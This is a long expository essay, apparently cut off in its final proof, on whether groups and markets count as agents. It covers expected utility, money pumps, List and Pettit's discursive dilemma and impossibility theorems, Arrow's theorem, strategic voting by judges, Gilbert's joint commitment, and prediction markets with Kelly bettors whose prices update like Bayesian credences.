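# Can groups and markets be agents, and are agents made of subagents?

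## What it takes to count as an agent

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists roughly agree that an agent is a system whose behaviour one can explain or predict by the beliefs and goals it acts on. We usually attribute beliefs and desires to single people, but a newspaper may also report that the market expects a cut in interest rates or that a company wants to buy a rival. Whether the market or the company is an agent is a question of composition, namely whether its members, who are already agents, make up a further agent with beliefs and goals that belong to the group as a group. People also say that part of them wants to quit a job while another part is afraid to. This raises a question of decomposition, namely whether a single agent consists of subagents, parts that have beliefs or goals themselves.

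Answering one question does not settle the other. Someone may accept that firms are agents but regard talk of subagents as a figure of speech, or the reverse. But the questions are connected. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that if individual minds consist of agent-like subsystems, as some philosophers and computer scientists have argued, then there is no privileged level of description at which agency is found. Answering either question requires knowing what an agent is, and the most exact account comes from decision theory.

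### Beliefs and goals as numbers

Decision theorists describe an agent's beliefs by credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and its goals by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the standard example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5 for her, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with her hands free has utility 10. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since she gets 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest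 expected utility, so it would take the umbrella.

Her choice depends on more than the order of the outcomes. If the same three outcomes have utilities of 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The new utilities put the middling outcome closer to the worst. On the original numbers, carrying the umbrella is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best outcome and the worst. On the new ones, it is only as good as a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best. The actual chance of a dry day, 0.4, falls between a third and a half, so taking the umbrella is better on the original numbers and leaving it is better on the new ones.

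Only the relative spacing of an agent's utilities matters, so doubling every utility, or adding seven to each, changes none of its choices. A 10 on Alice's scale therefore has no fixed relation to a 10 on Bob's, which is a problem for building a group's utility function by adding up its members' utilities.

Why suppose that an agent has such a scale at all? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that it must, provided that its preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a reference page on an online forum about rationality, lists them. In plain words:

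- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one to the other or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (The walker's even gamble was one of these.)
- Independence: mixing the same third thing, in the same proportion, into two gambles does not change which one it prefers. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

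The proof derives numerical utilities from preferences. It does not require the agent to have a brain or calculate anything, so a committee whose choices satisfied the axioms would have a utility function in the same sense as a person would. Whether people satisfy the axioms is doubtful. Expected utility theory predicts many real choices wrongly, and it also has critics as an account of ideal rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls even completeness and transitivity contentious, and some of the dispute is over agents that leave certain pairs of options unranked.

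### The money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who violates them can lose money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a version of this argument from 1955. A newly hired academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, because the better title matters more to her than the small difference in pay. For the same reason, she prefers B to contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers C to A, because the pay gap between them is large enough to outweigh the difference in title, so her preferences form a cycle.

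The dean offers to swap A for C if she pays him $20, and she accepts. She then pays $20 to swap C for B, which she prefers, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

An academic who knew the whole series of offers in advance could avoid losing money. If she accepted B, she would go on to pay for A, and she prefers C to ending up with A and less money, so she would stop at C. Gustafsson grants this and moves the payment to the start, in what he calls the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the dean announces three offers, to be made in order, and the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one. The first is to pay $20 and keep A, the second is to swap A for B for free, and the third is to swap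 A for C for free. Reasoning backwards, she knows she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At the first she is choosing between A less $20 and B, so she pays if she prefers A to B by more than $20. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers, but given her preferences, she would not refuse the third.

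The argument assumes that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still available. People who defend sticking to a plan deny this, and Gustafsson discusses their view in a later chapter. Even so, the money pump is a fair argument that circular preferences are a defect in a single agent.

Groups easily acquire such preferences. Suppose a third of a committee rank the contracts A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. No member's ranking is circular, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The dean could therefore do the same thing to a committee that put each trade to a majority vote.

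A group can also do badly without any circle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. From best to worst, each player's possible outcomes are defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, so both defect, and both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody in the group can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal.

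The philosopher Brian Hedden used this game to defend people with circular preferences. He argued that if two rational players can end up with an outcome they both like less, so can a person's successive selves, and the loss doesn't show that anyone is irrational. Gustafsson answers that the players get into trouble because they want different things, whereas the academic's successive selves share one set of preferences and can see what the earlier ones did. For composition and decomposition, the exchange matters more than its outcome because it shows that what counts as irrational depends on where we draw the line around an agent. The same wasted $20 is a mark of irrationality if one agent lost it but may be nobody's mistake if several did.

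### Three standards for groups

People break the axioms too, so it would be harsh to make groups satisfy them before counting as agents. Philosophers who argue about group agency mostly use looser standards, and they disagree about what a standard should measure.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define agency by how a system works. Their 2011 book *Group Agency* sets three conditions, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) interprets as each necessary and together sufficient. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on both. In List's example from *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The conditions don't require neurons, so a company might meet them with its sales forecasts, its profit target and the departments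 that act on the two together. People who happen to be walking down the same street don't meet them as a group. List thinks workers on strike don't either, even if they share an intention, because each worker still decides individually. On this view, a group whose members quarrel can still be an agent, provided that the organisation as a whole acts in a way that its goals explain.

Daniel Dennett's standard is instead based on prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes several ways to predict what a thing will do. We can use its physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. We can use its design, as we do when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. Or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what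 it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" believes.

Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but Dennett argues that how well it works is a matter of fact, so agency is not just in the eye of the observer. He uses a thought experiment borrowed from Robert Nozick. Martians with perfect physics could calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead without ever supposing that a broker wants anything. But they would miss a pattern. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and vocal sounds, and the effect on the market will be the same. Only someone who thinks in terms of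 beliefs and wants can see the pattern that unites those movements.

List treats Dennett's test as evidence of agency, not as its definition. If we can successfully interpret a firm as an agent, it probably has the three features, but having those features is what makes it an agent. The two standards usually give the same result for companies, but they can give different results. Dennett recalls an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best. This works a little as a rule of thumb for protecting a water pump. Lightning has no state that represents where the ground is, so it fails List's functional standard outright, but it only scores very low on Dennett's predictive one.

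Methodological individualists explain social events by what individual people think and do, and they reject the search for group agents altogether. Kirk Ludwig's *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) develops this view in detail, arguing that a collective action is one event with several agents and requires no additional group agent. When four people push a car out of the mud, for example, the pushing is a single event with four agents. Similarly, an individualist would read "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend, a reading that List discusses and resists.

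The individualist view is simpler, and it differs less from its opponents' view than the slogans suggest. List says in *Group agency and social ontology*, his summary of the work with Pettit, that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. Everyone in this debate agrees that a company depends on its staff. They disagree about whether every true statement about what the company believes or wants can be translated into statements about what its people believe or want. List and Pettit's best evidence that it can't is that a group can act on a judgement none of its members holds. An individualist also needs a better argument than that the members do everything the company does, because particles do everything a broker does, and the Martians' complete account of the particles did not show that there was no broker. An individualist can reply that describing a company in terms of its people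 still uses the vocabulary of belief and desire, and often predicts better, while describing a person in terms of particles loses that vocabulary. That seems right for many groups, so the question should be settled group by group.

### The triviality problem

If an agent is anything that maximises expected utility under some utility function, then everything is an agent, and asking whether groups or markets are agents is pointless. Take any object and say that every outcome has utility 7 for it. All its options then have expected utility 7, so whatever it does maximises expected utility. This description fits a puddle as well as it fits a person or a parliament. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) restate a classical version of this result from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. They note that a reward of zero everywhere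 is consistent with any behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that such a description makes no false predictions because it makes no informative ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) excludes this case by definition, since a system with a uniform utility function has in effect no final goals.

Banning constant functions is not enough, because one can also wait to see what a thing does and then credit it with wanting exactly that. Dennett's example is a lectern that stays put because it supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that sets every room to 20 degrees and so "wants" 20 degrees. These attributions could be refuted, for instance if the lectern moved, but whoever made them already knew what the object would do and chose the desire to fit.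 Dennett objects that the stance gives us no predictive power we didn't already have.

Unreachable goals pose another problem. If there is no cheese anywhere, all strategies for finding it are equally good, and a stone that cannot move does as well as it possibly could at finding cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises such cases against definitions based only on behaviour. A definition could exclude goals that a system cannot affect, but it would then depend heavily on what "affect" means.

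So attributing beliefs and goals to something is informative only if it rules out some behaviour, and useful only if it does so in advance or with less effort than the alternatives. Jørgensen and colleagues include a version of this requirement in their formal definition, under which a non-trivial agent must change how it responds in at least some changed circumstances.

Abel and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that somebody has to choose which goals count as meaningful and where the agent stops (is a person's walking stick part of the person?), and that these choices are arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because they also suggest that one might choose between such frames by how well each predicts and explains, and the frames differ greatly in how well they do this.

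The content of a system's states can also be more or less definite. One might say a plain thermostat believes the room is cold, but if the same device were connected to a water tank or a train, the same state would be "about" water or speed. Dennett imagines gradually giving the thermostat eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do unchanged and fewer rival accounts of what it believes.

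The same test applies to the newspaper's sentences. "The market wanted to go higher", written after a rise, rules out nothing, because the newspaper would have written the opposite after a fall. "The company wants to buy its rival" rules out quite a lot: other things equal, the company should not turn down a cheap offer from the rival's owners, and if a regulator blocks its first bid, it should look for another way. "The market expects a rate cut" also rules out some outcomes: if it is true, a cut should move prices very little, and a decision to leave rates alone should move them a good deal.

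## A panel of judges voting on connected questions

Much of the case for group agents rests on a problem that legal scholars noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose a firm sues a supplier for breach of contract. Under the law, the supplier is liable if there was a valid contract and the supplier broke it, and not otherwise. Three judges accept this doctrine but disagree about the case. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss an example of this kind, which they take from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager:

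| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the supplier break it? | Is the supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. If the court adopts the majority answer to each question, it holds that there was a contract, that the supplier broke it, and that the supplier is not liable. Judges 1 and 2 find that there was a contract, and Judges 1 and 3 find that there was a breach, but only Judge 1 finds both.

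With more premises, there may be no one who agrees with the majority on all of them. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if they believe the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises. Every premise therefore has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers oppose giving up the pay rise.

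Lawyers call the court's problem the doctrinal paradox, in which voting on the premises and voting on the verdict lead to different rulings. Philosophers speak of the discursive dilemma, in which the majority's views contradict one another. Mongin (2012) insists on distinguishing the two in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*. The theory that followed developed from the discursive dilemma.

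### Why no even-handed rule avoids it

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem is about aggregation rules that take in yes-or-no judgments, with no degrees of confidence, on a list of propositions. The list contains at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. (In court, these are the contract, the breach, liability and no liability.) List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are complete, so that she accepts every proposition or its negation; consistent, so that she never accepts both; and deductively closed, so that she accepts whatever on the list follows from her other judgments. They want the group's judgments to have the same three properties, and they put three conditions on the rule:

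- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided that each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and closed.
- Anonymity: if members swap judgments with one another, the result stays the same, so nobody's opinion counts for more.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

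No rule satisfies all these conditions for any group of two or more. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. In the table, two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that the supplier is not liable. The court must therefore accept all three claims or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, completeness forces it to accept that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that the supplier is liable, which is also a contradiction.

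The same thing can happen on a larger panel with an odd number of judges. We can add judges in pairs, one who answers yes to everything and one who answers no to everything. Each pair adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three claims, so the majority results stay the same. On an even panel, the judges can split equally over liability, and then the court must either accept both liability and its denial or accept neither. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also rules out two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and a rule under which the minority wins.

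List and Pettit admit that systematicity is the condition to doubt. If the law derives liability from the other two findings, there may be no reason for votes to settle all three in the same way. But later theorems do without most of this condition. Several pairs of authors proved versions of the result that Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls canonical. It requires only that the group's judgment on each proposition be determined by the members' judgments on that proposition and match them when they are unanimous. If the propositions are connected tightly enough, the only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, under which the group always adopts one particular member's judgments.

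### Arrow's theorem

The committee in the previous section that ranked three contracts in a circle had a similar problem, known as Condorcet's paradox. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. When two or more people rank three or more options, no rule for combining their rankings can meet four conditions and always give the group a complete and transitive ranking. The rule must accept every combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must prefer it too (the weak Pareto principle). The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Finally, no member can be a dictator, someone whose preferences always become the group's.

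In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a companion paper with the same main title, List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with Arrow's and find that neither follows straightforwardly from the other. Two of Arrow's conditions are weaker, since ruling out dictators demands less than anonymity, and independence lets a rule treat different pairs of options differently, which systematicity forbids. But List and Pettit don't need anything like the Pareto principle, so their theorem applies even to rules that ignore unanimous opinion.

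The subject matter also differs. We can rewrite a ranking as a set of judgments such as "A is at least as good as B". Transitivity connects these judgments much as legal doctrine connects the judges' answers, so Condorcet's circle becomes a discursive dilemma about rankings. We lack the information to turn the judges' answers into rankings, because a judge who finds a contract and no breach has not told us which of the other positions she thinks least bad. Suppose Judges 1 and 2 both rank Judge 3's position (no contract, but a breach) second. A majority then prefers Judge 3's position to each of the others, so there is no circle, but the discursive dilemma remains.

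### Ways out and what they cost

Under premise-based voting, the judges vote on the contract and the breach, and the court infers that the supplier is liable. Under conclusion-based voting, they vote only on liability and find the supplier not liable. Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, since votes about the verdict no longer count towards the verdict, and it would impose on the workers a pay sacrifice that all three oppose. It also requires agreement on which propositions are the premises. Legal doctrine can settle this for a court, but in other groups one member may reason from the premises to the conclusion while another is so sure the conclusion is false that she rejects a premise. Conclusion-based voting avoids this problem by giving up completeness. The court reaches a verdict but makes no findings about the contract or the breach, which is awkward if later cases depend on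 them.

The two rules also differ in accuracy. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), report an argument that premise-based voting is more likely to get the conclusion right if each judge is right about each premise more often than not and their errors are independent. But which rule is more accurate depends on the case. Suppose each judge is right about each premise with probability 0.7. If the supplier is in fact liable, the court says so 61% of the time under premise-based voting and 49% of the time under conclusion-based voting. If there was a contract but no breach, the supplier goes free 83% of the time under premise-based voting and 89% under conclusion-based voting. A court that most wants to avoid holding the innocent liable therefore has some reason to vote on the verdict. In April 2026, List's *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* announced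 newer work by the same pair on this kind of reliability. According to LMU Munich's *How groups make good decisions*, their findings should help groups choose the most reliable procedure for a given setting.

Many groups settle connected questions one at a time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. If earlier decisions bind later ones, the order can change the outcome. Suppose the judges vote in sequence and skip any question that their earlier answers have settled. If they begin with the contract and the breach, they find the supplier liable. If they begin with liability and then vote on the contract, they find that the supplier is not liable and the contract was valid, so there was no breach. If they begin with liability and then vote on the breach, they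 find that the supplier is not liable and there was a breach, so there was no valid contract. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among three different sets of findings from the same judges.

Under a distance-based rule, the group adopts the consistent set of answers that has the fewest disagreements with its members' answers, counting one for each question on which a member differs. Like the premise-based rule, it gives up systematicity, because votes on one question can affect the answer to another. For the workers, accepting the pay sacrifice and all its premises would mean six disagreements, while adopting any one worker's answers would mean four. The rule therefore rejects the sacrifice, but it needs a tie-break to decide which premise to reject. In the court, adopting any one judge's answers would mean four disagreements and rejecting everything would mean five, so even the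 verdict depends on the tie-break. Moen (2021) says in *Eliminating Group Agency* that the rule favors the premises in a case with the same pattern of votes, but a plain count gives a tie.

A group can also keep anonymity and systematicity and give up something else. Majority voting gives consistent results whenever the members can be lined up so that, on each question, everyone who answers yes stands on one side of everyone who answers no. If the number of members is odd, the majority's views are then those of the member in the middle. Discussion might produce such an ordering, but nothing guarantees it. Alternatively, the group can adopt only the claims that a large majority accepts. For three connected questions, requiring more than two thirds ensures consistency. If more than two thirds accepted each of three claims that can't all be true, fewer than a third would reject each one, so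 somebody would have to accept all three, which no consistent person does. On a panel of three, however, more than two thirds means everybody, so these judges would settle none of the questions.

### How members can game the rules

The judges have voted honestly so far, but suppose Judge 3 cares only about the verdict, which makes her "outcome-oriented" in Dietrich and List's terms. Under premise-based voting, her honest vote that there was a breach gives that premise a majority, and the supplier is found liable even though she thinks it is not. If she votes that there was no breach, the premise fails by two to one and the supplier is found not liable. Judge 2 could get the same result by denying that there was a contract. "Reason-oriented" judges, who care only about the findings on the premises, have no motive to lie under this rule. Under conclusion-based voting, neither kind of judge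 has a motive to lie, because the only vote is on liability and a false vote can only move the verdict away from the one she believes is right. Dietrich and List show that if everyone is outcome-oriented and votes accordingly, the two rules produce the same verdict.

In sequential voting, a judge can sometimes get a better answer on a later question by voting falsely on an earlier one. Suppose the court votes on liability and then on the contract. If everyone votes honestly, it finds that there was a contract but no breach, and Judge 3 disagrees with both findings. If she cares about the reasons, she does better to vote for liability, because the court then has to find both a contract and a breach, and she agrees with it about the breach. Under the distance-based rule, she can break the three-way tie by pretending to answer no to every question. Judge 2's answers then win, with only three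 disagreements with the reported views, and the court finds the supplier not liable.

Dietrich and List prove that a rule leaves no openings of this kind only if it meets two conditions. The group's answer to each question must depend only on the members' answers to that question, and extra support for a claim must never turn its acceptance into rejection. If the judges also vote on the legal doctrine, the only rules that meet both conditions, always give complete and consistent results, and can go either way on every question are dictatorships.

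As long as the doctrine is fixed, though, there is a loophole. The court could find a contract, a breach or liability only when all three judges do, and otherwise find that there was none. Its findings would always be consistent, and no judge could bring any finding into line with her own view by lying. This rule violates systematicity by treating yes and no unequally, much as a burden of proof does. In the example, the court would find no contract and no breach, although two of the three judges accept that there was a contract and two accept that there was a breach.

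### The argument for group agents

If this court's findings are complete and consistent, they contradict most of its judges on at least one question. Showing this doesn't require the theorem, because the majority's answers are inconsistent with each other, so any consistent set must differ from them somewhere.

List and Pettit base their case for group agents on this. An agent cannot sensibly act on contradictory beliefs, so a group that takes positions on connected questions and has to stand by them, as a party or a company does, must keep those positions consistent. To guarantee consistency whatever its members think, the group must sometimes hold a view that most or all of them reject. Knowing the members' views on an issue is therefore not enough to tell what the group's view on it is. Two groups with the same mix of opinions among their members can also hold different views because they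 use different procedures. List and Pettit conclude that we have to treat such a group as an agent in its own right to explain what it does.

A premise-based verdict may not match the judges' votes on that question, but it is still a function of their votes on other questions, and anyone who knows the votes and the rule can calculate it. The dilemma refutes the simple view that a group believes whatever most of its members believe, but it doesn't by itself show that the group is an agent in its own right. That further claim looks more plausible for groups that have no fixed priorities among questions. List and Pettit describe a "straw vote" procedure in which the members vote, notice that the results conflict, and then decide together which position to revise. To predict what such a group will conclude, one would want to know what positions it has already taken and which of them it is reluctant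 to give up, much as one would with a person.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same theorems. Moen (2024) points out in *Collective agency and positive political theory* that political theorists who model legislatures and parties usually take aggregation problems to show that groups are not rational decision-makers at all.

### Individualist replies

Ludwig's reply, which builds on his analysis of the four people pushing a car, is about what sentences on group action mean. His book *From Individual to Plural Agency* is the first half of a larger project. *The Architecture of Collective Action* (2020), a review of the book, summarizes the project as explaining plural action through individual action, and what institutions do through plural action. The discursive dilemma seems to challenge this account, because "the court holds the supplier liable" cannot mean that the judges,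 or most of them, think so. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offered it as a counterexample, and Ludwig answered in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017) that the objection relies on a simplified version of his analysis. An individualist can also answer that the judges, by voting under a rule they all accept, together make liability the court's official finding, and none of them needs to believe it. This explains the verdict as an act but is less helpful for predicting the court's next ruling, which may depend more on its recorded positions than on what the judges privately think, although the judges know the record too.

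In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) accepts that groups have intentions but denies that these are always rational. Flanagan argues that we can't ask a group what it intends, as we can a person, so we can discover its intentions only by applying a rule to its members' attitudes. If the rules we actually use do not guarantee rational results, some group intentions will be irrational.

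Real courts provide evidence for this. In National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer (1949), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal statute by five votes to four. Three justices relied on one ground and two on another, and a majority of the Court rejected each ground. Justice Frankfurter, dissenting, complained of "conflicting minorities in combination", but the ruling was still the Court's decision. Evidently we credit groups with decisions without first checking that their reasons cohere. However, Flanagan's stronger conclusion depends on a strict idea of rationality. Premise-based voting is a rule that produces consistent results, but Flanagan does not count them as rational because the group has not reflected on them. If consistency is enough for rationality, a group's intentions can both follow a rule and be rational.

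Moen first objects that judges can vote strategically. If Judges 2 and 3 both care about the verdict, they will vote against whatever they need to, and the supplier will be found not liable under the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based rules. If both care about the reasons, Moen argues, the supplier is liable under all three. The outcome then depends on the judges' preferences and not on the procedure that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own. Moen (2023) also invokes Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour.

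This proves less than Moen wants. Suppose Judge 2 cares about the reasons and Judge 3 about the verdict. If they vote as Moen says such people will, the supplier goes free under the premise-based rule and is liable under the conclusion-based one, so the procedure still matters. And reason-oriented judges have a motive to lie under the conclusion-based rule only because Moen's version makes the court adjust its findings on the premises to fit the verdict. In Dietrich and List's version, the court makes no findings on the premises, so those judges vote honestly and the supplier goes free.

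Another of Moen's examples is harder to dismiss. All three members of a party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, and since they are unsure how the others will vote, they vote against every premise of the case for cuts. The party therefore denies that greenhouse gases cause global warming, though every member believes it. Moen argues that an agent's beliefs should generally follow the evidence and that only the members' scheming can explain why this party's do not. That may be right, but people also deny inconvenient facts, and we could predict the party's behaviour rather well by assuming that it denies global warming because it doesn't want to regulate. Moen grants that if members valued honest voting for its own sake, the procedure would control the group's views, as List and Pettit require. On their account, then, whether a court is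 an agent depends partly on how honestly its judges vote.

### Joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks instead that groups are distinctive because of a bond between their members. In her best-known example, two people are out for a walk. They become jointly committed once each has openly shown the other that she is ready to commit herself, with the other, to walking as a body. Neither can then end the commitment just by changing her mind, and if one strides off without a word, the other is entitled to complain.

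Gilbert explains group belief in the same way. A group believes something if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, which means talking and acting together, as far as they can, like a single believer. Three judges could be jointly committed to the view that the supplier is liable even if two of them privately disagree. This explains why Judge 2 would be at fault if she announced on the court's behalf that the supplier was not liable, which the argument from consistency does not explain. Gilbert's account also covers far more groups, including two people walking together, whereas List and Pettit have in mind organisations that keep their attitudes coherent over time.

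Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, thinks that ordinary intentions are enough for walking together, provided that they mesh and each person knows about the other's. He does not attribute these intentions to a "superagent", and he thinks obligations often accompany shared action but are not part of what it is. Gilbert replies that two people could have such intentions without either having standing to complain when the other wandered off. Other critics find her account of group belief circular, because "believing as a body" seems to presuppose the idea of a group that believes. She answers that the phrase only describes what the members have to do, which is to imitate a single believer. Critics also object that people can jointly commit to a view because it is convenient, whereas belief responds to evidence. Gilbert responds that philosophers should not assume that collective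 belief has every feature of individual belief. That is fair, but it makes the word "belief" less informative when we apply it to groups.

*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how humans evolved the ability to coordinate their intentions. An evolutionary account may well explain how people became able to walk or hunt together, but it doesn't solve the judges' problem, which arises only after they have agreed to decide cases together.

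Individualists respond to joint commitment by trying to explain it in terms of individuals. Ludwig has tried this with a related theory by Raimo Tuomela, who held that people can act in an irreducible "we-mode", in which members act for a group reason, succeed or fail together, and are collectively committed. Tuomela reports in *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* that Ludwig thinks an account in terms of individuals can satisfy all three conditions. If that works for collective commitment, it may work for Gilbert's kind too. The walkers would still owe each other an explanation for wandering off, but only because they had come to an understanding as two individuals.

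## A prediction market whose price is read as a belief

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events. The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and nothing otherwise. Someone whose credence in the event is 0.7 expects the contract to pay 70 cents, so she has a reason to buy below that price and sell above it. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down until buying and selling balance, somewhere between the credences of the most doubtful and most confident traders.

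Like a probability, the price also lies between 0 and 1. The prices of a contract on an event and a contract against it should add up to $1, because exactly one of them will pay. News reports often present a 62-cent contract as a 62% chance. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (He and Treich, 2012) quotes a group of economists, including Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that one interpretation of a 53-cent contract on a candidate is that the market "believes" the candidate has a 53% chance of winning. It is hard to say whose belief this is, since the traders disagree and perhaps none of them has a credence of exactly 0.53.

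### Betting by the Kelly rule

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) gives the strongest reason to read the price as a belief. In its model, every trader follows the Kelly rule, which sets each stake so that the trader's wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. Staking everything on every favourable bet would maximise her expected wealth, but a single loss would wipe her out, while tiny stakes would make her wealth grow slowly. Following the rule is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, doubling one's money is worth the same whether one starts with $100 or $1 million, and losing all of it is infinitely bad. A trader whose credence p is higher than the price m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the event. If p is lower, she stakes (m − p)/m of it against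 the event.

Suppose Alice and Bob each own half the money in a market, Alice's credence in an event is 0.8, and Bob's is 0.4. At a price of 0.6, Alice stakes half of her 0.5, which buys 0.417 contracts on the event. Bob stakes a third of his 0.5, which buys 0.417 contracts against the event at 0.4 each. The two orders match, so the market clears at 0.6.

| | Credence | Before | If the event happens | If it does not |
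|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's wealth | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Bob's wealth | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| Price for the next such event | | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

The same result holds for any number of traders. At price m, a Kelly bettor with wealth w and credence p wants w(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts, where a negative number means a bet against the event. These orders must add up to zero, which happens only when m is the average of the traders' credences, weighted by their wealth.

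Now compare the market with one person who is tossing a bent coin. She thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, so her credence in heads is 0.6. The coin lands heads. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the chance it gave to heads, and to divide by 0.6. The first hypothesis goes up to 0.667, the second goes down to 0.333, and her credence in heads on the next toss is 0.667. These are exactly the market's numbers, and the match is general. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m, which is Bayes' rule with shares of wealth in place of probabilities. (A similar rule can shift influence between two owners of one robot, and some proposed artificial reasoners are built as internal markets.)

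The price responds to evidence just as a rational person's credence would, even though Alice and Bob never change their minds and only the distribution of money changes.

### How far the market can fall behind its best trader

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that, over a long run of events, such a market forecasts almost as well as whichever trader turns out to be best. They score forecasts by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 1 loses nothing, a forecast of 0.8 loses 0.22, and one of 0.4 loses 0.92.

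The proof takes only a few steps. Each round multiplies a trader's wealth by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the price gave it. After many rounds, the logarithm of her wealth is therefore

ln(starting wealth) + (the market's total loss) − (her total loss).

Her wealth can't exceed all the money in the market, which counts as 1, so this sum can't be greater than zero. The market's total loss is therefore at most her total loss plus ln(1/starting wealth).

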